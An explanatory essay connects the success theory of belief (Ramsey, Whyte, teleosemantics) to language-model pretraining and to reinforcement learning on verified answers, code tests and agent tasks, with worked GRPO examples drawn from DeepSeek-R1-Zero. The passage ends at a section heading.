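# Reinforcement learning on verifiable outcomes and the success theory of belief

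## Belief as what makes action succeed, and why text prediction fits it badly

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind about the content of beliefs, or what makes one belief about the weather and another about a bridge. According to the theory, a belief's truth condition, the way the world must be for the belief to be true, is whatever condition makes the actions it guides succeed. Someone who believes that a bridge is safe walks across it, and the walk goes well if the bridge is safe. The belief's truth condition is therefore that the bridge is safe.

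Philosophers developed this theory with animals and people in mind. It fits language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, awkwardly because they first learn to predict text, and a good prediction of a text can be a false statement about the world. Developers then train many of today's models further by rewarding answers that prove correct, code that works and tasks that get done. Whether such rewards can turn a predictor into something with beliefs depends on what the theory requires of a belief and where text prediction falls short of it.

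### Ramsey's chicken and Whyte's principle

The theory goes back to a single page of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium by Frank Ramsey and G. E. Moore. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who wrote the opening half, imagined a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. We can say the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous and mean only that it avoids them. But the caterpillars may also be green and slow, so something has to connect the behaviour with their being poisonous in particular. Ramsey suggested that avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, since a chicken that avoids harmless caterpillars misses a meal. More generally, he suggested that "any actions for whose utility p is a necessary and sufficient condition" might count as a belief that p, where p stands for any way the world might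 be. Such a belief is true if p, that is, if the actions are useful.

Ramsey used a belief's usefulness to find out which condition the belief is about, not to define truth. He thought that truth itself needs hardly any theory, since to call it true that Caesar was murdered is only to say, perhaps with more emphasis, that Caesar was murdered. The hard part is to explain what makes a mental state a judgment that Caesar was murdered and not a judgment about something else. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey’s Principle Re-Situated*, give an example from the philosopher David Papineau in which people going into a fight may do better for believing, falsely, that they will not get hurt. The whole range of actions the belief would lead to, with all sorts of goals, fixes its truth condition, and a lucky benefit on one occasion does not change that.

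Ramsey did not offer the chicken formula as an account of all beliefs. After discussing the chicken, he set that kind of belief aside and turned to beliefs that people express in words, which he considered the proper subject for logic. He thought the importance of these beliefs also lay in their causes and, above all, their effects. J. T. Whyte applied the formula to all beliefs in 1990. In his wording, quoted in Nanay's *Success semantics* (2012), a belief's truth condition is whatever "guarantees the fulfilment of any desire by the action" that the belief would cause in combination with that desire.

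The word "any" matters because a single action seldom determines what a belief is about. A chicken might be right to refuse a caterpillar because the caterpillar is poisonous or because the chicken would choke on it. Two flatmates might both believe that there is milk in the fridge. One, a thirsty student, opens the fridge to get a drink. The other is expecting a guest who always finishes the milk, so he opens the fridge to take the milk out and hide it in the cellar. The two results have nothing in common, so neither can be what the shared belief is about. If the fridge holds only juice and the milk is on the table, the student still gets her drink, but her flatmate finds no milk to hide and the guest sees it. If the fridge is empty, both fail. Both succeed only if the milk is in the fridge. As Dokic and Engel put it, the truth condition is the part of the situation that stays constant whatever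 goal the agent pursues.

Because of the word "would", the principle covers the actions that a belief is disposed to cause, even if the occasion for them never comes. It therefore applies to beliefs that a person is not acting on, which is most of them at any given time. But it applies only to full beliefs, those that a person simply holds to be true. Somebody who gives rain an even chance may stay at home to avoid a wet picnic, but no state of the weather corresponds to that half-confidence in the way that milk in the fridge corresponds to the belief that there is milk there. Dokic and Engel do not regard this limit as a defect, because the principle is supposed to determine what a belief is about, and one must know that before one can say how strongly someone holds it.

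The same formula can also be used to test whether a system has a belief at all. *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017) gives the example of a desk. A person's state is the belief that there is a desk in her room if it tends to combine with her desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil them if there were a desk there. If she wants exactly one desk, the state will lead her to turn down a friend's offer of another. On this theory, we can attribute beliefs to a system based on what its states would make it do. The system doesn't need a brain, but it does need something that plays the role of desire, and some behaviour that can go well or badly.

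Critics object that no single fact guarantees success, because success also depends on other beliefs and on unforeseen obstacles, such as a jammed fridge door. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas 2018) argues that later repairs to the theory do not solve this problem. Critics also object that a theory which explains beliefs by desires must then explain desires. Nanay responds with a more modest account, close to Ramsey's, that covers only the simple states that directly guide bodily action. That restriction would exclude nearly everything language models do, because they do it in words.

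### Success now and success in the past

In these formulas, success can mean either what would make the action succeed now, given the agent's present goals, or the past successes that led the agent to keep the state it acts on. Dokic and Engel take the first, forward-looking reading over the second, historical one. They hold that the facts that make an action succeed exist at the time of the action and typically have nothing to do with how the agent's mind evolved. Ramsey's chicken fits both readings equally well, which may be why the difference is easy to miss. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful today if they are poisonous, and the chicken avoids them because of what happened to it before.

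The historical and forward-looking readings can give different verdicts when circumstances change. Suppose a farmer moves the chicken to a yard where caterpillars that look the same are harmless, but a hawk watches the bushes they live on. Avoiding the caterpillars still benefits the chicken, but now because of the hawk. On the historical reading, the chicken's state is still about poison, because the chicken learned to avoid such caterpillars when they were poisonous, so the state is false in the new yard. The forward-looking verdict is less clear. The hawk makes avoiding the caterpillars useful in this yard, but a defender could answer that the chicken would act on the same state in other places and with other needs, and that the hawk doesn't explain why the action succeeds across all those cases.

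Philosophers who favour the historical reading usually express it in terms of functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that the content of a mental state depends at least partly on functions, and a function is usually what natural selection, or some similar process, selected a thing for. A state's selected function is therefore fixed by the past effects that caused it to persist or grow stronger. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because the pumping kept our ancestors alive and the noise did not. A heart that skips a beat still has that function but briefly fails to perform it. Theories of content must allow for this kind of failure because beliefs can be false.

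The standard example is a frog. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, takes it over from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Frogs snap their tongues at little black things that fly past. A black pellet would set off the same snap, so one cannot read off from the behaviour alone whether the frog is after flies or after black specks. Its history helps. The little black things that frogs caught in the past tended to be flies, or at any rate nutritious, and that is why the disposition to snap at them survived. Had they been pellets, it would have died out. Their blackness was merely what they happened to look like. So the frog succeeds when it catches a fly and fails when it catches a pellet, however accurate its aim. (Whether the right description is "fly" or "something nutritious" is a further matter, which the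 example does not settle.)

Following Shea, Williams lists three kinds of process that can do this: natural selection over generations, a disposition's contribution to keeping an individual organism alive, and learning from feedback. The frog example involves natural selection, and the chicken example involves learning.

The inclusion of learning on the list matters for machines. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that a theory which grounds content solely in evolutionary history will struggle with language models, since they did not evolve biologically. It also discusses "Swampman", an imagined creature with the right internal organisation but no history, whose states Shea accepts would at first have no settled content. A trained network differs from Swampman because it has a long, well-documented history of feedback, which strengthened some of its dispositions and weakened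 others according to their results. The warning therefore holds against theories that admit only evolution, but has little force against one that also admits learning. The interesting question for such a theory is what the feedback was about.

One could also combine the two readings, and Dokic and Engel distinguish four ways of joining Ramsey's idea to biological function. In Papineau's version, beliefs have the biological function of leading to success when they are true, so the function gives the content directly. Ruth Millikan looks at the conditions under which the part of the organism that uses a state did what evolution selected it to do. A third version uses selection only to determine what desires are for, and then derives the contents of beliefs from Ramsey's principle. A fourth holds that truth guarantees success only in a normal environment, and uses selection to determine which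 environments are normal. Dokic and Engel reject the fourth version. They also reject the third, because they think nobody can say what a desire is for without already appealing to beliefs. The third is still tempting for a system with no evident desires, because its training history might supply the missing goal.

### What a text predictor succeeds at

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Williams's example, the phrase "statistical relationship" might be split into three tokens, "stat", "istical" and "relationship". In the first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, the model receives a stretch of existing text and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that follows in the text, then slightly adjusts the network's connections so that this token would get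 a higher probability next time. It repeats this over a vast quantity of writing. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) lists the sources as electronic book collections, encyclopedias and, above all, the internet. The model produced by this stage, before any training with rewards, is called the base model.

The measure of success in pretraining is usually a simple formula:

loss = −ln p(the token that came next, given the tokens before it)

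Training lowers the loss. If the text continues with "Warsaw" and the model had given "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9, the loss at that point is about 0.11. If the model had given it only 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. *Words as Difference Makers* reports that performance by this measure depends in an almost law-like way on the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing power used in training. Improvement by this measure is improvement in predicting text. The loss is calculated from the probability the model gave to the token that came next in some document, so the capital of Poland can affect it only through what people wrote about it.

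Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Most people do not hear the news at first, so they still complete the sentence "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw" too. That answer now fails if the model's task is to name the capital, but it is as successful as before if the task is to predict the most likely next word, because the statistics of human writing have hardly changed.

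Retraining on the latest text would not help. Suppose that, of a hundred new documents containing the sentence, 95 continue with "Warsaw" and five with "Kraków", and that each name is one token. A model that gives the two cities probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an average loss of about 0.20. A model that correctly favours "Kraków" and reverses those probabilities has an average loss of about 2.85, so pretraining would push it towards the wrong answer.

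A person who has missed the news also says "Warsaw", but her belief is plainly false, for the same reason as in the example of the milk in the fridge. If she wants to hand in a petition at a ministry, she takes a train to the wrong city. If she wants to win a quiz, she loses. Her belief combines with many desires to produce many actions, all of which succeed only if Warsaw is the capital. The predictor doesn't fail in this way, because all it does is continue texts, and its continuation is fine.

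One could object that people ask language models questions and use the answers, so the model's task is to answer questions, and it has failed at this one. Williams grants that this description is available, but says that every account of a model's task in terms of meaning and fact has a rival in terms of tokens and probabilities. To choose between them without relying on what we happen to find natural, Williams proposes looking at the training history, as with the frog. Black things in the frog's past were often food, and its behaviour succeeded because they were food. Similarly, true completions are often likely ones, but pretraining rewards them for being likely. It therefore favours a false completion that writers use all the time over a true one that they seldom use. A user who books a train because of the model's answer does have goals that the facts can frustrate, but pretraining is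 over by then, so her wasted journey changes nothing in the network.

The forward-looking reading gives much the same result for a base model on its own. Whyte's principle requires a desire, and the only apparent candidate is an aim to continue the text as people would. An output that serves this aim succeeds if the text does continue that way. If the model were connected to a robot or a booking system, the facts could prevent its outputs from achieving a goal, but we would still have to show that the goal was the model's own and not its operator's.

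The argument doesn't depend on how often a capital moves without being reported. Capitals seldom move in secret, and when one does move, newspapers and other texts soon reflect the change. But to tell which of two properties that normally occur together is the standard of success, we need a case where they separate, however rare. The frog example works the same way, although few people throw pellets at frogs. There are also real cases. Williams suggests that "Australia" probably occurs more often near "Sydney" than near "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often near "Lagos" than near "Abuja". In some texts, the false answer is the right prediction. If a document purports to come from someone with a poor grasp of geography, a good predictor should get the capitals wrong in the way that such a person would.

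The Warsaw example also leaves open whether a model represents the facts on its way to likely text. To imitate a poor geographer, a model might start from an internal record of which city is the capital of which country, then shift its answer away from the truth. Williams thinks it conceivable that pretrained models work like this. It is just as conceivable that they go straight from patterns among country names to patterns among city names, with no step whose function is to match the political map. In either case, the standard for the model as a whole is the text. The difference lies in the model's internal states, which are the patterns of activity and the lasting settings inside the network that affect its output. A part can have its own function within a larger system. Heart valves, for example, have the function of stopping blood from flowing backwards because this helps the heart to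 pump.

An experiment would therefore have to examine the network's internal states. Williams proposes altering the network's activity once so that the arrangement of its states for countries and cities matches the real map more closely, and once so that it matches the statistics of the words more closely. Places like Australia, where the map and the statistics diverge, would make the two alterations distinguishable. If the closer match with the map improves the model's output more, the model relies on the map. For a base model, however, "improves" has to mean that the output becomes more probable as text. An experimenter who counted correct capitals would be applying a standard that pretraining never applied. Researchers have evidence that pretraining alone can produce states that track places and times, but it is harder to establish whether models use those states in the required way.

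Even on the favourable answer, pretraining would preserve a base model's internal map of the world only as long as the map helped predict what people write. It would work against the map wherever the two diverged, as it would for Kraków. Williams argues that a later stage of training can change this by adding a different kind of feedback. In the case Williams discusses, developers train a model on human ratings. The raters can mark an answer down because it is false, and a second network learns to imitate their ratings and is used to adjust the model.

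## How models are trained on checked answers, executed code and completed tasks

In the training Williams discusses, a human rater and then a network that imitates the rater judge the model's answers, so the facts affect the reward only through those judgments. For some tasks, a computer program can judge the answer instead, by comparing a number with the known solution to a problem, running code to see whether it works, or checking a shop's records to see whether an order went through. Training on such checks is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It takes place after pretraining, in a reward stage where the results of the checks determine which outputs become more likely. The program that checks an outcome and returns the reward is called the verifier, and one complete attempt at a problem is called a rollout.

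### One training step

Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model. In a training step, the model makes several attempts at a question, such as a competition problem whose answer is 12. The attempts differ because the training program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Each attempt contains reasoning and then a final answer in a marked place where the verifier can find it. The verifier returns a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The training program compares each reward with the group's average, then adjusts the network's connections to make attempts with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. In practice, each step covers a batch of many questions.

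Over many steps, the adjustments push up the value of a formula called the objective:

objective = average reward − β × drift from the reference model

When every reward is 0 or 1, the average reward is the share of attempts that pass the check. The reference model starts as a copy of the model from the beginning of the reward stage. The drift measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from those of the copy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and β determines how much the drift counts.

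DeepSeek estimates the drift on an attempt as r − ln r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability of producing the attempt divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero if the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on two of its reasoning models, β is 0.001. If the current model is twice as likely as the reference model to produce an attempt, the penalty is about 0.0002, which is tiny compared with a reward of 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift from a recent version of the model and only loosely limited drift from its starting point. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) leave out the penalty in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, citing studies in which removing it made no significant difference.

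The raw reward would be a crude basis for each adjustment, because an attempt with a reward of 0 would have no effect at all. GRPO uses the advantage instead, which compares an attempt with the others at the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that the model makes eight attempts at the competition problem and two of them end in 12. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The training program therefore makes the two correct attempts more probable and the six wrong ones less probable, and it pushes three times as hard on each correct attempt as on each wrong one. (As *OR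 Else* (2026) points out, the values depend on the convention for calculating the standard deviation. The other common convention gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

The rarer a correct attempt is, the more strongly training reinforces it. If only one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65. If seven are correct, each gets only about +0.38, and the failure gets −2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a trade-off in dividing by the standard deviation. The division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the attempts have the same result, whether right or wrong, and some researchers have proposed leaving it out. But without it, a rare correct answer to a hard question would count for less, and such answers may be what the model most needs to learn from.

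If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from such a group. The reward stage can therefore only strengthen what the model already does sometimes but not always.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a correct attempt begins with a mistake and later corrects it, training makes both the mistake and the correction more probable. This matters less over thousands of questions, because training raises and lowers the probability of moves that are equally common in correct and wrong attempts about equally often, while moves that mostly occur in correct attempts become more probable. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version of GRPO, called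 process supervision, that scores each step of the reasoning separately, which requires a way to judge each step.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second network to predict how much reward an unfinished attempt will earn. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this network is usually about as large as the model itself, and its predictions are unreliable for long reasoning because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at first. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each attempt with the others in its group. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and used them for 16 successive adjustments, so by the last adjustment the model differed slightly from the one that had written the attempts. GRPO handles this with a safeguard taken from PPO. It tracks how much more or less probable each attempt has become since the model wrote it, and limits how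 much this change can increase the attempt's influence.

### One number for the whole attempt

In the reward stage, the model writes the text itself, and each attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long, receives a single score. Both this stage and pretraining adjust the logarithm of the probability of some text. Pretraining uses text written by other people and gives all of it positive weight, whereas the reward stage weights each of the model's attempts in proportion to its advantage, which may be negative. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) stress in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these reinforcement learning methods learn only from samples that the current model generates.

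In the example of the Polish capital, the model gives "Kraków" a probability of only 0.05 after pretraining on the new documents. Suppose the reward stage includes the question, with "Kraków" as the correct answer. "Warsaw" then gets no reward, no matter how many people write it. In about 34% of groups of eight attempts, at least one answer will be "Kraków", and if it is the only one, it gets an advantage of +2.65. The other 66% contain only wrong answers and have no effect. Over many groups, the model would come to answer "Kraków".

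But this procedure rewards "Kraków" only if someone has put it in the answer key. If the key still listed "Warsaw", the same procedure would reward "Warsaw". The move of the capital affects the reward only through text that somebody wrote, although that person was trying to record the capital, not to predict what others would write.

Zhou and colleagues show how close this kind of check can come to prediction. Suppose that only one string of characters counts as correct, and that the model has finished its reasoning and is about to answer. It earns 1 if it produces that string and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward equals the probability it gives to the string. In such cases, the reward stage therefore has a very short target text for the answer, but none for the reasoning.

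They used this result to train models without a verifier. Their method, VeriFree, replaces the model's own answer with the reference answer and rewards the reasoning according to how probable it made the reference answer. A base model with eight billion parameters scored 59.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. It scored 67.2% after training with VeriFree and 65.9% after training with another language model as the verifier. The corresponding scores after training were 63.5% and 63.0% for a model half that size, and 46.9% and 47.0% for the smallest model. The probability of the reference answer was thus about as useful a training signal as a verifier's judgment.

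The reward stage still differs from pretraining. The reference answer is in the data because someone considered it correct, whereas a document is in the pretraining data because someone wrote it. Verifiers also often accept more than one string. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a problem for which 8/5 and 1.6 are both right, and a verifier that accepts both is rewarding the number, however it is written. But the connection with facts weakens when researchers extend such methods to tasks without a correct answer. *NOVER* (2025) applies a similar reward to creative writing and translation. In creative writing, the reward depends on how well the model's reasoning helps to predict one particular story, although many quite different stories would have been just as good.

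### Matching a final answer

The best-documented example of training on answers to mathematical problems is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025. Newer models have overtaken it, but DeepSeek described its training in detail, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the R1 work "quite influential". R1-Zero is also an unusually clean case, because DeepSeek applied the reward stage directly to a base model. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) notes that developers often train a model to imitate worked examples first, especially if it will use tools or browse the web.

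The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The questions for the reward stage included 26,000 mathematical problems, ranging in difficulty from regional contests to international Olympiads, each with a number, an expression or an equation as its answer. They also included programming problems, logic puzzles and multiple-choice science questions. The DeepSeek team gave the model a short instruction to reason first and then answer, with each part between special markers, and a separate reward for following this format. They put no other constraint on the reasoning.

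For each adjustment, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts. After 10,400 adjustments, it had made about 5.3 million attempts. During training, DeepSeek tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition whose answers are numbers. The average share of single attempts that were correct rose from 15.6% at the start to 77.9% at the end. Taking the model's most common answer over 16 attempts raised this to 86.7%, well above the average for human competitors.

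The model's attempts also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried alternative solutions. At one point in training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. The verifier checked only the final answer, so this behaviour was not rewarded directly. The simplest explanation is that attempts in which the model rechecked its work passed more often. But the growth in length alone is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because work cited in *OR Else* found a bias in GRPO that can favour longer attempts. Researchers also disagree about how much of the improvement consists of new abilities.

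During an attempt, the model's only input is the question and the text it has written so far. Its output therefore changes its later input, but nothing outside the model responds to what it writes, including any wrong steps, until the verifier checks the final answer. By then the attempt is over, and the result can affect only later attempts, through changes to the network. The *Nature* version of the report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), lists the inability to use search engines or calculators among the limitations of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero.

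This isolation comes from how the model worked, and the check doesn't require it. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) trains models that call tools while solving mathematical problems, and a simple rule still checks the final answer. Such a model can get an outside result partway through its reasoning and change its approach.

A final answer can also be right by luck or through bad reasoning, and a verifier that checks only the answer will still reward it. Checking a full proof would avoid this, but DeepSeek left proofs out of its mathematical questions because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. Formal proofs are easier to check because every step is written in a language so precise that a program such as Lean can test it against the rules of logic. One invalid step makes the whole proof fail, so a lucky guess at the conclusion does not pass. However, the program cannot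 check whether the formal statement expresses the problem that the mathematician had in mind.

### Running code against tests

For programming tasks, the verifier runs the model's program on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with those a correct program should give. Any program that passes the tests earns the reward, even one that works in a way nobody thought of, so nobody has to write a reference solution. Yue and colleagues write that a model can hardly pass a full set of tests by guessing, but it may guess the right number in mathematics.

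DeepSeek's training questions included 17,000 problems from programming competitions. The model could not see the tests for these problems, which measured speed as well as correctness. Another 8,000 problems came from bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain code. For each, the model received a description of the bug, the faulty code and some tests that the code failed, and had to fix the code so that it passed. At the end of its training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved 50.0% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems. DeepSeek did much less of this training on larger software projects because running the tests took too long.

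Someone also has to create the tests used to check code. To prepare worked examples for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two competition sites that don't publish their tests. It had an earlier language model write programs to generate test inputs. It then ran solutions that people had submitted to the sites, discarded the tests that correct solutions failed, and kept a selection of those that incorrect solutions failed. A program that passes these tests may still contain mistakes they don't detect.

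In the simplest arrangement, the attempt ends once the model has written one program. Yue and colleagues describe one such model, CodeR1-Zero, which other researchers trained on 12,000 programming problems in 832 steps. The training started from a relatively small model that had already learned to follow instructions, as is usual for code. Like a model solving mathematical problems, such a model sees no results while it writes. Its program runs only after the attempt has ended, so the model doesn't find out if it crashes.

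Other researchers return the test results to the model so that it can try again. In *MURPHY* (2025), the model writes a program, the tests run, and the model receives any error messages and failing tests together with the task and its previous attempt. It then revises the program, and the cycle repeats until the program passes or the model runs out of turns. Here the model's output changes what it later observes, because a program that divides by zero produces a different message from one that never stops running.

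Many systems use such feedback only when solving a problem for a user, without updating the network. *MURPHY* extends GRPO so that the model also learns from the feedback. Suppose the model's first program fails on an empty list, and the error message leads it to a second program that works. If training only added turns and judged each program on its own, the first would get no reward. *MURPHY* therefore passes some of the credit for a later success back to the earlier attempts that led to it.

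*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) has a model simulate running the programs it writes. For each test it has been shown, the model predicts what its program will print, and it uses these predictions to decide whether to submit the program or fix it. Each prediction is right or wrong about what a particular program will do with a particular input, and the answer need not appear in any existing text. At the start of training, however, the predictions may be so poor that the model learns to ignore them. The paper proposes giving the model the actual results at first and possibly switching to its own predictions later.

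A bad program has limited consequences, though. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* that a model can always recover from a faulty program in a single turn, by discarding it and writing a correct one. They therefore reward each turn separately, without working out how the turns of a long attempt depend on one another. After several bad programs, the model has lost some time, but the problem is unchanged and the model has more information about it.

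### Inspecting the end state of a task

A model that carries out tasks, called an agent, can create more serious problems for itself. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent receives a request, writes down some reasoning and takes an action, such as a search or a click. The environment responds with an observation. The agent adds this to its record of everything so far and uses that record to choose its next action. In *TAPO* (2026), each action moves the environment into a new state, where the agent must then act. A reward typically arrives only at the end, when the verifier determines whether the task has succeeded.

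ALFWorld, a simulated household, is a common training environment. The agent might have to put a clean mug on a shelf by giving commands such as going to the sink or opening a cupboard, and it sees only what is visible from where it is. The verifier then checks the state of the household. The agent fails if it says the mug is on the shelf but has left it in the sink, and it can succeed even if it describes its actions badly. The mug exists only as data in a simulator, but the agent can change that data only by giving commands, not by describing the mug.

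*Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that expects to find a key in a box, opens the box and finds it empty. If the agent doesn't revise its picture of the situation, it may keep inspecting the same place and move further from its goal. When it fails, the single reward at the end doesn't show whether it was mistaken about the key or chose a bad action given what it knew. The reward for a success can be just as uninformative, because the agent may have found the key by chance.

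Researchers trained a small language model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a suitable product. An agent that buys the wrong product in WebShop cannot start again, as it could after writing a faulty program. The researchers compared ordinary GRPO, which gives one reward for each complete attempt, with a method that also made the agent write down its understanding of the situation and checked this against its next observation. With the second method, the agent succeeded in 93.2% of the household tasks and 75.1% of the shopping tasks, up to 20.4 percentage points better than with ordinary GRPO. It also reached GRPO's final level in about 35 rounds of training, less than half as many as GRPO took. The agent therefore learned more when it also received feedback from the environment during the task than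 when it received only a single reward at the end.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how training conditions affect agents that use tools to plan trips with many simultaneous requirements. About 1,000 training examples of mixed difficulty gave the best results, both on trip planning and on other tasks. Smaller models did better when the researchers changed the rewards in stages, while larger ones learned efficiently from a simpler scheme. An unstable environment made agents worse during training. This is to be expected, since an environment that fails at random can penalize a sensible action, and the training program cannot distinguish that penalty from one caused by a bad action.

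The agent reads its observations as text, but the training program normally adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens that the agent produced. Predicting that a cupboard will be empty or that a page will fail to load is therefore useful only if it helps the agent choose actions that lead to success. In pretraining, the model would have been trained to predict the words on a web page too.

Some environments, however, themselves depend on text prediction. Training against real online services is expensive and can be unstable, so DeepAgent, a system described in the survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), trains with a language model that simulates them. When the agent requests a hotel's prices, the simulator generates a plausible reply. The agent's actions still affect what it observes, and it can still succeed or fail at its task, but the prices are another model's predicted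 text and don't come from a real hotel.

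## The argument from checked outcomes to belief, and its first two premises

In pretraining, a model that repeats a common mistake loses nothing by it. In the reward stage, a program that crashes earns no reward, even if programmers write similar programs all the time. This difference supports an argument that the reward stage gives a model beliefs:

1. The truth condition of an internal state is the condition that makes the actions it guides succeed.
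2. When rewards depend on checked outcomes, the model's success depends on facts other than facts about text.
3. The fact on which success depends is the one we name when we say what the model believes, and not merely the verifier's verdict.
4. The reward strengthens particular internal states, and these states serve varying goals, as beliefs do.
5. The reward stage gave the states this role, and pretraining did not.

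Therefore, the trained model has beliefs that the base model lacked.

If the first four premises are true, the trained model has beliefs. The comparison with the base model also depends on the fifth premise. If pretraining had already given the states their role, the trained model could still have beliefs, but they would not come from the reward stage.

### A guard against an empty list

Suppose a model's task is to write a program that reads a shop's records and prints the average refund for each customer who has had one. The model's program collects each customer's refunds in a list, adds them up and divides the total by the number of refunds. Customers who have never had a refund have empty lists, so the program tries to divide by zero and crashes. A guard, which is a line of code that skips any customer whose list is empty, prevents this.

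The model makes eight attempts, two of which contain the guard. The verifier runs all eight programs on several sets of records and compares the results with those of a trusted solution. One set includes a customer without refunds, so the two programs with the guard pass and the other six crash. Training then makes the two successful attempts more probable. Suppose that just before writing the guard, the model was in an internal state that tends to occur when a list may be empty, and that this state made the guard more likely. Over many such tasks, training strengthens the connection between the state and the guard.

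According to the argument, this state is the belief that the list may be empty. The guard succeeds because the list may be empty (premise 1), and whether a program crashes depends on the records it runs on, not on what programmers usually write (premise 2). We say the model believes something about the list, not about the verifier (premise 3). The state contributed to the success and could help the model find a bug in someone else's program or decide which tests to write (premise 4). Before the reward stage, the same pattern of activity, if it existed at all, only helped predict that programmers often write a guard at such a point (premise 5).

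The word "may" needs care because success semantics seems to fit full beliefs better than partial ones, although *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) says that the theory's defenders also have an account of what partial beliefs are about. A model that was unsure whether a list was empty could add a guard as a precaution, and the guard would work whether or not the list was empty. It is better to treat the state as a full belief, either true or false, that at least one customer in all the records the program will process has had no refund.

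### Premise 1: which circumstances, and what evidence?

Premise 1 is success semantics, so it faces the same objection, that no single fact guarantees success. For example, a program with a guard can still fail because it misreads the dates. The Cambridge philosopher D. H. Mellor tried to solve this problem by relating each belief to its circumstances. *Tempered Pragmatism* (Rumfitt, 2016) discusses Mellor's example of a man who walks to a pub because he wants a cider and believes that the pub is open. To get his cider, the man must also be able to reach the pub, and the pub must have cider. Mellor holds that, given all these other conditions, the man gets his cider if and only if the pub is open.

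The belief that the pub has cider would help cause the same walk, and its truth matters just as much. Mellor distinguishes the two beliefs by the other actions they would cause. Someone who wanted a beer might walk to the pub because he believed it was open, but believing it had cider would give him no reason to go.

Rumfitt asks which circumstances Mellor has in mind. If they are the ones in which the man gets a cider exactly when the pub is open, the theory is true by definition and explains nothing. Rumfitt therefore considers a second reading, on which they are the circumstances in which the belief and the desire are each necessary, and together sufficient, to send him to the pub. On this reading the theory is false. The man may set out with the false belief that he has money, and get no cider even though the pub is open. Or the pub may be closed, and a friend in the car park may give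 him a bottle.

In the coding example, we can specify the circumstances without circularity. We take a program that works for every customer with refunds, and run it with and without the guard. If some customer has had no refund, only the version with the guard passes, but if every customer has had one, both pass. The guard therefore succeeds whether or not the list may be empty, while Ramsey's formula requires it to succeed only if the list may be empty. The chicken loses a meal when it avoids a harmless caterpillar, but an unnecessary guard does almost no harm. On the forward-looking reading, then, the state must also guide actions for which a mistake matters. If someone asks the model whether a program can crash, for instance, a false "yes" is as wrong as a false "no".

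The historical reading handles low-effort precautions better, because it depends on which fact explains why training strengthened the state. When no list was empty, attempts with the guard did no better than attempts without it, so all the strengthening came from tasks in which a list was empty. This reading also does not require guaranteed success, so it is enough that frogs caught some flies, even though they often miss.

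Rumfitt also objects that Mellor considers only a belief's effects and ignores its causes. Someone pretending that it is raining may act as if it were, but if he can plainly see that it is dry, he does not believe it. Beliefs must generally respond to evidence. The coding model, however, could pass all the same tests by habitually adding a guard to every list, which would not show that it had registered anything about a particular list. Since unnecessary guards do so little harm, the reward might well produce such a habit. To attribute the belief, we would need to find that the state occurs when the task allows an empty list and not when the task rules one out.

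### Three earlier arguments about human feedback

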